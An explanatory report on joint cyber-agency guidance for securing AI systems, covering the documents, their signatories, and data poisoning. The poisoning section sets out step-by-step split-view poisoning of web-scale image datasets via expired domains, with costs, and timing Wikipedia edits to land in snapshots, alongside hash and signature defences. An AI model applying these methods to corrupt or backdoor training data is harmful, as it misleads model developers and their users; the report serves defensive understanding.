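# Joint guidance by Five Eyes and Asian cyber agencies on securing AI systems

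## What the joint documents are and what they protect

Since November 2023, the national cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have published a series of joint documents on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack. Agencies from other countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, have joined them on some of the documents. One agency usually leads the drafting and the others co-seal the document, meaning that their names and logos also appear on it. The documents are non-binding advice. Their intended readers range from companies that build AI products to organisations that only use them, and advice for the first group can be of little use to the second.

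### Threats to AI and threats from AI

Criminals and hostile states can use AI to attack ordinary computers, even when the victim owns no AI, and they can also attack AI systems themselves. According to *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), a separate publication from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), attackers build AI models into their workflows to scout networks, develop attack tools and analyse stolen data, and people with little skill can now produce malware that once took a specialist.

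The joint documents cover attacks on AI systems that an organisation runs or uses, whether the target is the system's data, its model or the software around it. For example, someone might tamper with the records from which a bank's fraud detector learns. This is a threat to AI, whereas a fraudulent email written with a chatbot is a threat from AI. A better spam filter might stop the email, but it would not prevent the tampering.

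In December 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines on cyber security and AI that makes much the same distinction. The profile has three focus areas, called Secure (protecting the components of AI systems), Defend (using AI for cyber defence) and Thwart (stopping attacks that use AI). The joint documents fall almost entirely under Secure.

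NIST draws the three areas as overlapping circles, and they do overlap in practice. According to *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guide led by the US National Security Agency (NSA), attackers may take over an AI system that somebody else has deployed and use it maliciously, which makes the system both a target and a tool. A security team that buys an AI product to watch its network also acquires one more AI system that an attacker can try to fool, so ASD's ACSC asks organisations to protect their defensive AI against the same techniques as any other AI.

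### A model and its parts

In these documents, AI mostly means machine learning. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC) and its partners published the earliest, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, in November 2023. It defines its subject as software that recognises patterns in data without a human having to program the rules, and that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning. This definition excludes programs that follow hand-written rules. The NSA's later *AI Data Security* (2025) uses a wider definition from a US statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Its advice is still about machine learning.

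ASD's ACSC illustrates one of the threats with an insurance company whose AI model quotes prices to customers. Suppose the company sells car insurance. An older quoting program would contain rules written by an actuary, such as a surcharge for drivers under 25. The insurer builds the AI model from records of past customers and their claims, called the training data, rather than from written rules. During training, a program estimates what a past customer's claims would cost, compares the estimate with the actual cost, and slightly adjusts a large set of numbers so that the next estimate is closer. It repeats this for all the records, usually many times.

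Those numbers are the model's weights. They make up the model together with the structure that determines how the computer combines them, and they contain whatever the model has learned about young drivers or fast cars. A person who copies the weights has in effect copied the model and gets the benefit of the expensive computing, data collection and research that went into it, which is why NSA singles out the weights as a particularly critical component to protect. The training data also needs protection because a model learns its decision logic from data, as NSA points out, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic without editing any code.

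The insurer can fine-tune a model that another company has trained, such as a language model, instead of training one from scratch. This means training the model further on a smaller collection of the insurer's own data, such as transcripts of customer calls. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the transcripts need the same protection as the original training data. So do users' ratings of the model's answers, if the insurer uses them for further training.

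Inference is the use of a trained model to produce an output. The insurer's model takes a customer's age, car and address and returns a price, normally without any change to its weights. A language model's input is a text called a prompt. It contains the customer's question and usually standing instructions from the insurer, such as to quote only for private cars. Users often never see those instructions, but they shape every answer. The UK NCSC and its partners count prompts, along with models and data, among the assets that an organisation should track and protect.

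An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. A price-comparison website could query the insurer's model through an API without holding the weights. The insurer may also use an API itself, if it rents a language model from an AI company and sends its customers' questions there. In that case it has no weights to guard, but it still has to worry about what it sends.

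Security specialists classify what can go wrong by which of three properties is lost. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see something. Integrity means nobody has altered it without permission and others can rely on it. Availability means it works when someone needs it. The NSA centre that led two of the joint documents has a stated goal of improving all three for AI systems.

| Part of the system | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
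|---|---|---|---|
| Training and its data | Outsiders cannot read customers' claims records | Nobody has added false claims or altered real ones | The insurer can find the records again when it has to retrain |
| Fine-tuning | Call transcripts stay private | Only transcripts that the insurer has checked shape the model | The insurer can repeat the fine-tuning after an incident |
| Model and weights | A competitor cannot copy the file | The weights in service are the ones the insurer tested | A clean backup can replace a damaged copy |
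| Inference | A quote discloses nothing about other customers | The price follows from the customer's true details | Quotes arrive while the customer is still waiting |
| Prompt | Personal details and standing instructions reach only those entitled to them | No planted instruction changes what the model does | The insurer can restore its instructions if someone deletes them |
| API | Only customers and approved partners can connect | Requests and answers arrive unaltered | A flood of automated requests does not shut out real customers |

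The rows are not independent. ASD's ACSC chose the insurer example to show that a competitor with no access beyond requesting quotes could request enough of them to build an approximate replica of the model. The competitor would use the API normally and never obtain the weights file, but the insurer would still lose much of the value of its investment.

### The documents in order

The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* came first, in late November 2023. The UK NCSC led the work with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and CISA (2023) presented the Guidelines as a complement to the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the US government. In June 2023, Lindy Cameron, then head of the UK NCSC, had warned in a speech about the dangers of adding security to AI systems years after their design. The UK NCSC described the Guidelines as an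 international effort to deal with that problem. The advice therefore covers a system's design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

The Guidelines are mainly for developers, which they call "providers". The notes that ASD's ACSC (2023) published with the text define a provider as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The insurer would qualify even if it had hired a contractor to build the quoting system around a rented model. The agencies want providers to take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain because they think users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks themselves. Providers should test a system's security before release, but the Guidelines don't cover tests of its safety or fairness.

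*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, led by ASD's ACSC, followed in January 2024. It advises organisations on using AI systems securely and refers developers to the Guidelines. ASD's announcement, *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence*, is addressed to medium-sized businesses and large organisations. The advice covers systems that an organisation hosts itself as well as those a vendor hosts. Most of it consists of twelve questions for an organisation to ask itself, such as whether it can try the system in a low-stakes setting first. Some of the questions, such as how it will back up the model and its training data, apply only to an organisation that holds those things.

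ASD's ACSC lists five concerns in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*:

- data poisoning
- manipulated inputs, under which it places prompt injection and adversarial examples
- hallucination by generative AI
- privacy and intellectual property
- model stealing

The agency adds that it does not mean to discourage anyone from using AI. Unlike the other threats, hallucination requires no attacker. ASD's ACSC cites a 2023 legal brief, researched by a lawyer using ChatGPT, in which a New York judge reportedly found at least six court cases that did not exist. The agencies evidently take security to include whether an organisation can rely on what its AI produces, as well as keeping intruders out.

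*Deploying AI Systems Securely* appeared on 15 April 2024. NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC), set up the previous September, led the drafting, and NSA (2024) called the document the centre's first guidance. The document expands the parts of the Guidelines on deployment and operation and draws on the defences in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. NSA intended it mainly for owners of US national security systems (government networks for military, intelligence and classified work) and companies that supply the US armed forces. NSA also considers the advice useful to anyone who brings AI into a managed computing environment, especially where the threat and the stakes are high.

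The scope is narrower than the title suggests. NSA and its partners wrote for organisations that take a model developed elsewhere and run it themselves, on their own premises or in a private cloud (computing capacity reserved for a single organisation). They state that the practices do not apply to organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. The guidance would therefore apply to the insurer if it bought a language model and installed it on its own servers. If its staff only use a vendor's chatbot in a web browser, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* fits their case better. The exclusion leaves out a great many organisations, but it is reasonable because customers of an online service have no model weights or servers to secure.

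The AISC also led *AI Data Security*, which came out on 22 May 2025 and builds on the deployment guide. It covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. It maps these to a six-stage life cycle taken from NIST. Supply-chain risk is present in all six stages. Malicious modification becomes a risk once an organisation collects data. Drift, which like hallucination can happen without an attacker, becomes a risk only when the system is in use.

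According to NSA (2025), the guidance matters most to organisations that use AI in daily operations or plan to, especially those in US defence and national security. The guidance itself also names civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, and it applies to systems run on premises or in the cloud. A good part of the advice, however, concerns people who compile large public datasets or train general-purpose models, and few organisations that only use AI do either. For those organisations, the practical part is often what to demand of suppliers, such as a model developer's assurance that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised.

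ASD led only one of the three central documents, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. ASD's ACSC co-authored *Deploying AI Systems Securely* and *AI Data Security*, but the United States led the work on both.

ASD's ACSC led two later guides on narrower subjects. The first, published in October 2025 for organisations that develop or deploy AI, covers the AI supply chain, meaning the data, models, software, hardware and outside services that go into a system (ASD's ACSC, 2025). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* announces a revised edition, released with partner agencies in March 2026. The second guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), was published in May 2026 for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It covers AI agents, which are systems built around a model,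 usually a language model, that plan and act through other software with little human intervention.

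## Which agencies signed which document

### What co-sealing means

The agencies often call putting their names and logos on a joint document "co-sealing", but they do not appear to have publicly defined what this implies. *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's announcement of the November 2023 Guidelines, comes closest to an explanation. It said that agencies from 17 other countries would "endorse and co-seal" the text, which suggests that a co-sealing agency approves of the content as well as adding its name.

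The lead agency is a co-sealer too. When NSA released *AI Data Security*, it put itself first in a list of six co-sealing agencies.

The credits don't show which agency wrote what. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* lists all seven participating agencies as authors, but CISA, one of the seven, says in its alert *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* that NSA's centre published the guidance "in collaboration with" the others. The six agencies behind the 2026 guide to AI agents all call themselves "authoring agencies", but in the supply-chain guide ASD's ACSC uses the term "co-sealing agencies" only for its seven partners.

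The supply-chain guide also provides the best evidence of how co-sealing works. ASD's ACSC first published the guide alone. South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) later described how it came to sign. According to the Asia Business Daily's *NIS and Overseas Cybersecurity Agencies Announce AI Supply Chain Risks*, ASD was worried about dangers such as hidden backdoors in complex AI supply chains, prepared recommendations, and asked NIS to take part.

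The partners revised the text as well as signing it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a list of "co-seal changes" with the revised edition. The agencies added sections on assessing supply chain integrity, revising an organisation's risk management, quarantining and testing external data, and testing a model's performance. They also expanded several explanations and added links to partners' own publications, but left the overall structure largely as it was. The list does not attribute any change to a particular agency, so readers cannot tell whether, say, Singapore proposed new text or only approved it.

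An agency that signs commits to little beyond publicly supporting the advice. The disclaimer in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guide, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, states that neither the Australian government nor the co-sealing agencies accept liability for losses from relying on it. The guide is not legal advice and does not endorse any commercial product. Organisations are expected to choose which measures to put first based on their own risk assessment. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, NSA and its partners likewise expect readers to adapt the practices to their own circumstances.

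An agency's signature also does not make the advice law in its own country, though some of the publicity around the Guidelines could suggest otherwise. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, called them a "historic agreement that developers must invest in, protecting customers", although no developer had a legal duty to follow them. AFCEA's *AI Cybersecurity*, an article from a US association for military communications and intelligence professionals, uses the phrase "landmark agreement" in its headline but correctly refers to "nonbinding recommendations" in its text.

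In *AI Data Security*, NSA and its partners tell organisations to keep data on storage devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption modules. The British, Australian and New Zealand agencies co-sealed the document. They presumably consider the recommendation good advice, but co-sealing it did not commit them to making a US standard compulsory at home.

In the Guidelines, the UK NCSC and its partners list the co-sealing agencies and separately thank organisations that contributed to the document but did not sign it. These contributors include the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI.

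### The signatories

Four of the Five Eyes countries have their national cyber security centres inside their signals intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications. ASD's ACSC belongs to the Australian Signals Directorate, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security to the Communications Security Establishment, the UK NCSC to Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre to the Government Communications Security Bureau.

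The United States has no single equivalent, and up to three of its agencies sign. CISA is the civilian agency for cyber security and critical infrastructure. NSA is the signals intelligence agency and also protects military and other national security systems. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates cyber crime.

The table covers the three central documents, the Guidelines that preceded them, and four later publications. "Lead" marks the agency or agencies that led the work. One of the later publications, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), concerns the computers that control physical equipment, such as dams and wastewater plants. It covers physical safety as well as security because a wrong output can injure people. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether a particular use is justified,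 set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

| Document | Canada | Australia | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | US, UK, New Zealand and other partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (November 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes, two bodies | Yes | Yes | UK (lead, with CISA); NSA, FBI; New Zealand; Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Nigeria, Norway, Poland |
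| *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024) | Yes | Lead | Yes, two bodies | No | Yes | CISA, NSA, FBI; UK; New Zealand (two bodies); Germany, Israel, Norway, Sweden |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | NSA (lead), CISA, FBI; UK; New Zealand |
| *AI Data Security* (May 2025) | No | Yes | No | No | No | NSA (lead), CISA, FBI; UK; New Zealand |
| Principles for AI in operational technology (December 2025) | Yes | Joint lead | No | No | No | CISA (joint lead), NSA, FBI; UK; New Zealand; Germany, Netherlands |
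| Supply-chain guide, revised edition (March 2026) | Yes | Lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | NSA; UK; New Zealand |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) | Yes | Lead | No | No | No | CISA, NSA; UK; New Zealand |
| Statement by Five Eyes agency heads (June 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | CISA, NSA; UK; New Zealand |

Accounts differ on the number of signatories to the Guidelines. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency described them as led by the UK NCSC and endorsed by 23 agencies from 18 countries. AFCEA reported 22 signatory nations in its headline, but its article describes the United States as joining 21 other agencies and ministries, so the headline writer seems to have counted agencies as countries. The listed signatories come from 18 countries. The UK press announcement omits one signatory, Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which the Guidelines list.

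National announcements can also mislead by naming only some of an agency's partners. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) counts 14 agencies from ten countries besides the Australian lead. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of the same guide, lists partners only from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which makes the guide look like a purely Five Eyes publication.

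ASD's ACSC gives 16 October 2025 as the supply-chain guide's date of first publication, on a web page that now lists all the partners. This has caused confusion about when the partners signed. They joined for the March 2026 revision.

Sources also disagree about who led the guide. BABL AI's *International Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on AI and Machine Learning* (2026), a news item from a company that audits AI systems, names the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security as the leader. The Centre wrote only that it had "joined" ASD's ACSC in releasing the guide. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), from a regulatory news service, correctly describes the seven partners as having updated and co-signed an Australian document.

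### Gaps among the Five Eyes

The Australian, British and New Zealand centres and NSA signed all eight documents. Canada signed all except *AI Data Security*. That document and NSA's press release list the same six agencies, without Canada, so the omission is not an error in the document's credits. The agencies have not published a reason for it, and Canada does not appear to have endorsed the document later.

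Canada did not sign *AI Data Security*, but it signed the March 2026 supply-chain guide, which refers readers to that paper for more on protecting training data and cites it as confirmation that attackers are already poisoning such data. Signing a guide that cites the paper is a weaker endorsement than signing the paper itself, but it suggests that Canada does not reject the advice.

Outside this series, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security announced in *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence* that it had joined France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, in recommending a risk-based approach to AI systems and their supply chains. The supply-chain guide from ASD's ACSC and its partners lists the French document as further reading.

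Canada's announcements sometimes differ in emphasis from the documents they announce. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* opens by warning that "malicious cyber actors" might take over an AI system. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's announcement, *Joint advisory on deploying AI systems securely*, warns that state actors in particular might do so. Such statements are Canada's own view, and the other agencies have not signed them.

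US agencies' participation has changed more. CISA, NSA and the FBI all signed the first five documents in the table, but NSA is the only US signatory of the supply-chain guide. CISA signed the agent guide two months later, but the FBI did not, and no FBI official signed the June statement. The agencies have not publicly explained these absences either. A US company looking for supply-chain advice from CISA, its main civilian contact on cyber security, can find some in *AI Data Security*, which CISA signed and which covers part of the same ground as the supply-chain guide.

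### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Two Japanese bodies signed the Guidelines and *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*: the National center of Incident readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity (NISC), which coordinated the government's cyber security policy, and the Cabinet Office's Secretariat of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy, whose remit is much wider than security. ASD describes *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* as co-sealed with "the international intelligence community". That phrase fits the Five Eyes centres but not a science policy secretariat, which is one reason to treat it with care.

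The National Cybersecurity Office has since succeeded NISC, so the two names in the lists of signatories refer to a continuing agency. The office was using its new name by 27 October 2025, when it issued a release with Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) and the national police about an international meeting on ransomware. It signed the supply-chain guide the following March, this time without the Cabinet Office secretariat.

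Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, a Japanese law firm, described the office as endorsing the supply-chain guide. The firm took this as a sign that AI security needed coordinated standards and oversight, and was no longer a narrow technical problem for individual vendors or governments. The firm does not attribute this interpretation to the office. The guide sets no common standard and creates no oversight body.

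South Korea's signatory, NIS, is the country's main intelligence agency and is also responsible for securing government networks. It signed the Guidelines in 2023, did not sign *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* two months later, and then signed the supply-chain guide. Neither NIS nor the other agencies have published a reason for the absence.

NIS said more about the supply-chain guide than about any of the others. When it announced the guide on 5 March 2026, an official told the Asia Business Daily that the recommendations mattered because they organised AI-specific risks from a supply-chain perspective and aimed to prevent incidents rather than respond to them. The official added that NIS would use its partnerships with major countries to support the safe use of AI in South Korea, but NIS did not announce any new requirement for Korean companies. It had already distributed its own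 AI security guidebook in December 2025.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), the national authority for cyber security, has signed the same three documents as Japan: the Guidelines, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* and the supply-chain guide. In a brief notice on the Guidelines, CSA said that following them would help providers build AI systems that work as intended, are available when needed and do not reveal sensitive data. In another, it summarised the purpose and scope of *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. It did not explain in either notice why Singapore had signed, and it promised no action of its own. CSA publishes separate guidelines on securing AI systems, which the supply-chain guide recommends as further reading.

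None of the three countries signed the other five documents. The choice of lead agency doesn't fully explain this. The United Kingdom or Australia led all three documents with Asian signatories, and US agencies led or jointly led three of the five without them, but Australia also led the agent guide, which has no Asian signatory. The agencies did not reserve all five for the Five Eyes either, since Germany and the Netherlands signed the principles on operational technology. Here too, the agencies have published no reasons.

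The missing signatures matter less in practice than the table might suggest. All three Asian agencies co-sealed the supply-chain guide, which recommends *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, *AI Data Security* and the principles on operational technology, none of which they signed. A company in Seoul or Singapore has the same access to this advice as one in Sydney and is no more legally obliged to follow it.

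### The statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six Five Eyes agencies or their cyber security branches issued *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page statement to business leaders. The signatories were Stephanie Crowe of ASD's ACSC, Rajiv Gupta of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Catriona Robinson of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, Richard Horne of the UK NCSC, acting director Nick Andersen of CISA, and David Imbordino of NSA's Cyber Security Directorate. The same six organisations had written the agent guide the month before, but this time the officials signed by name.

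The statement also differs in subject, as it is mainly about threats from AI, which the other documents largely leave aside. The six officials expected frontier models (the most capable ones) to exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. They believed AI was already lowering the barriers for attackers and shortening the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its use in an attack. They therefore wanted boards and executives to treat cyber security as a core business risk and make sure their defences would work in a real incident.

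They asked leaders to take five practical steps:

- disconnect systems that do not need to be exposed, and limit access to the rest
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- restrict and regularly review who can reach critical systems
- rehearse the response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen

All five actions would have made sense before anyone used AI. The officials acknowledged that the actions were not new but argued that they had become more urgent. If attackers need less time to exploit a flaw, a company that takes a month to install an update runs a greater risk than it used to, even if its own systems haven't changed. The statement contains no advice on data poisoning, prompt injection or the theft of model weights, so an organisation that wants to protect its own AI still needs the earlier documents.

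The officials also urged organisations to use AI in their defence, for example to find vulnerabilities earlier and to spot unusual behaviour on a network. In the agent guide, however, ASD's ACSC and the same partners recommended using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and responding to a cyber attack is risky and sensitive. The two recommendations are compatible if the defensive tool only reports what it finds and a person decides how to respond, but the officials didn't say in their statement how much freedom such tools should have.

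Two of the agencies followed the statement with their own announcements. On 24 June, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), the federal government's technical and operational authority on cyber security, urged organisations across Canada to act on the risks from frontier AI. In the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, dated 23 June, Robinson told organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents, and for the resulting disruption to business. The New Zealand centre had gained access to frontier models and was working with their providers to understand the risks. It also planned further advice for business and government, and was working to make security part of the government's digital procurement from the start. The joint statement does not commit the other five agencies to anything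 similar.

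## Data poisoning

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data so that the finished model behaves wrongly. The attacker doesn't have to alter the model directly. For example, an attacker could add a few hundred invented claims for red cars to the car insurer's records. Training would adjust the model's weights to fit the invented claims along with the real ones, and the insurer would start overcharging drivers of red cars.

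Some poisoned models become less accurate or more biased. Others contain a backdoor and behave normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd phrase, appears in the input. In the March 2026 supply-chain guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that the size and complexity of training datasets can make poisoning hard to detect, especially if someone compromised the data at its source.

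### Bias, drift and tampering with the model

Biased data can make a model go wrong in much the same way without an attacker. If the insurer's records come mostly from city drivers, the model will misjudge rural ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners match the risks in their guide to a NIST catalogue of attacks on machine learning, but they list no match for low-quality or biased data because it is not an intentional attack.

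Typing errors and deliberately falsified records can look identical in a spreadsheet, and an organisation that finds false records may never learn which kind it has. The same cleaning helps with both, which is presumably why *AI Data Security*, by the NSA and its partners, discusses accidental errors, duplicates and statistical bias alongside deliberate poisoning.

Data drift is a change in the data a working model receives, compared with the data used to train it. It can happen even when the training data was sound. If the insurer trained its model when nearly all its customers drove petrol cars, and many now drive electric cars that cost more to repair, its quotes will gradually become too low. The NSA and its partners consider this kind of decline natural and expect operators to update their models regularly.

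An attacker can also alter a finished model, for instance by editing the file that holds its weights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call this model poisoning. It can cause the same symptoms as data poisoning, including a backdoor, but the remedy differs. The insurer could repair an altered model by retraining it on its original records, whereas retraining on poisoned records would reproduce the fault.

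### The Tay chatbot

*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, by ASD's ACSC, illustrates data poisoning with Tay, a chatbot imitating a teenage girl that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Its profile, quoted in Scherer's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), promised that "the more you talk the smarter Tay gets". Within 24 hours, Tay was using abusive language towards others. According to the agency, users had fed it such language, and it had trained itself on those conversations.

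The Tay case partly fits the definition, because the users acted deliberately and a system that learns from strangers' messages lets them write its training data. However, much of the abuse may have had a simpler cause. According to IFLScience, Tay repeated whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and Microsoft had not given it a filter for bigotry or obscenity. Repeating a sentence on request does not require learning from it, so Tay would have done this even if Microsoft had switched off all further training.

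It is unclear from public accounts how much of Tay's remaining abusive output came from learning. Tay is therefore a mixed case, partly data poisoning and partly the misuse of a badly designed feature. It was also unusually easy to notice, because everybody could see the result within a day. The attacks that NSA and its partners describe in *AI Data Security* would be much harder to notice.

### Split-view poisoning

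Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than image files. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million addresses, each with a caption. Curators often publish addresses instead of pictures because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Developers then download the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years after the curator collected the addresses. By then, an address may lead to a different picture.

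Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this gap. They called the technique split-view poisoning, and it works as follows:

1. The attacker searches the public list for addresses on expired domains, meaning website names whose owners have stopped paying for them.
2. The attacker buys the domains that host the most listed images for the least money.
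3. The attacker places new pictures at the old addresses. The captions are part of the published list and stay the same, so the attacker picks addresses with captions that suit the purpose.
4. Anyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the attacker's pictures, for as long as the attacker keeps the domains.

The attacker does not have to break into anything or know when a download will happen.

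NSA and its partners report that about $1,000 often buys enough control for effective poisoning, and that $60 can sometimes be enough. They attribute the work to "various industry professionals", but cite only the paper by Carlini and colleagues, who were at Google, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, the security company Robust Intelligence and the university ETH Zurich.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets to find out how much an attacker could buy. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar was offering it for sale. They ranked the domains by images per dollar. The table gives their results for five datasets, with the approximate number of images that each percentage represents.

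| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |

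Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to expire, but new ones are vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because the curators had spent nearly a year collecting the images.

The $60 figure is the yearly cost of controlling 0.01% of a dataset. For LAION-400M, which has 408 million images, that is 40,800 images at about a seventh of a cent each. With $1,000, the attacker gets at least 204,000 images at about half a cent each. The price per image rises because the attacker buys the cheapest images first.

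Whether 40,800 images are enough depends on the attacker's goal. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model misclassified a picture they had chosen in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they made a filter for sexual content flag a harmless picture in more than 90% of attempts.

The $60 budget would thus buy about 40 times as many images as these attacks used. This comparison somewhat overstates what an attacker could do for $60, because Carlini and colleagues selected images with suitable captions from domains costing $1,000 in total, and the cheapest $60 worth of domains might not include enough such images. NSA and its partners leave out both the 0.01% figure and this complication, so their readers don't learn what $60 would buy.

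This attack also needs victims who still download the old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. Even by this strict standard, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

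### Frontrunning poisoning

Training datasets often include text from Wikipedia, which anybody can edit. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, so a false statement inserted at a random moment will probably disappear before anyone copies it. But Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling the live site and instead offers them complete snapshots, taken twice a month. If a page contains a false statement when Wikipedia takes a snapshot, the statement stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later.

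A frontrunning attacker edits the page just before the snapshot copies it. The attacker has to predict when that will happen, because a snapshot of the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues found this easy to predict, because Wikipedia announces when each snapshot starts and its software copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The time between the start of a snapshot and the copying of a given article is therefore about the same as in the previous snapshot. If the previous snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 07:40, and the next begins at 02:00, the attacker should expect it to reach the article at about 09:40.

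These predictions were mostly correct to within about 30 minutes, and the estimates of past copying times they were based on had a similar margin of error. On average, an attacker should therefore be able to place an edit within an hour of the snapshot. About 32% of the reversals in Wikipedia's edit history took more than an hour.

An edit can fail because the software has already copied the page, or because a volunteer removes the edit before the software copies it. Carlini and colleagues calculated the share of edits that would avoid both problems at different lead times. The highest share was 6.5%.

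The analysis estimated that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, though NSA and its partners write that it "demonstrated" this. Carlini and colleagues worked only from past edits because they considered a live test unethical. They made cautious assumptions about timing and assumed that the attacker would try each page only once. But they ignored Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on abusive users, which they acknowledged would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%.

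A much smaller share could still do damage. Wikipedia makes up about 1.5% of the Pile, a collection of training text, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be roughly 0.1% of the Pile, ten times the 0.01% that earlier poisoning attacks had often required. The danger may be greater in other languages because developers often rely more heavily on Wikipedia for them. Carlini and colleagues estimated rates for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English edition, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

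### What the defences catch

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one pixel of a picture produces a different code. The NSA and its partners advise curators to publish a hash with every item on their lists. They advise developers to recalculate the hash after downloading each item and discard any item that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning, since the attacker's picture will not have the original's hash.

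The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. Two years later, NSA and its partners still gave LAION-2B as an example of a vulnerable dataset, which is fair only for developers who do not check the hashes.

Strict hash checking also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website shrinks its images to save space. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would have lost about 60% of the available images. Hashes that tolerate small changes do not solve the problem because attackers can design images to fool them.

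A hash also cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the hash was calculated. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that such checks only compare data with its source and do not cover changes made before publication. If a Wikipedia snapshot contains a vandal's false statement, its hash will still match for every developer who downloads it.

Wikipedia itself therefore needs to defend against frontrunning. It could copy its articles in random order, so that attackers would not know when to make their edits, or hold each snapshot back while volunteers review recent edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither option helps much if reviewers cannot recognise an edit as malicious, and pages with few readers would remain easier targets.

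NSA and its partners recommend digitally signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign their revision. Anyone who can replace a file may also be able to replace its published hash. A digital signature makes this harder because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, though anyone can check it. The agencies also recommend newer types of signature that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

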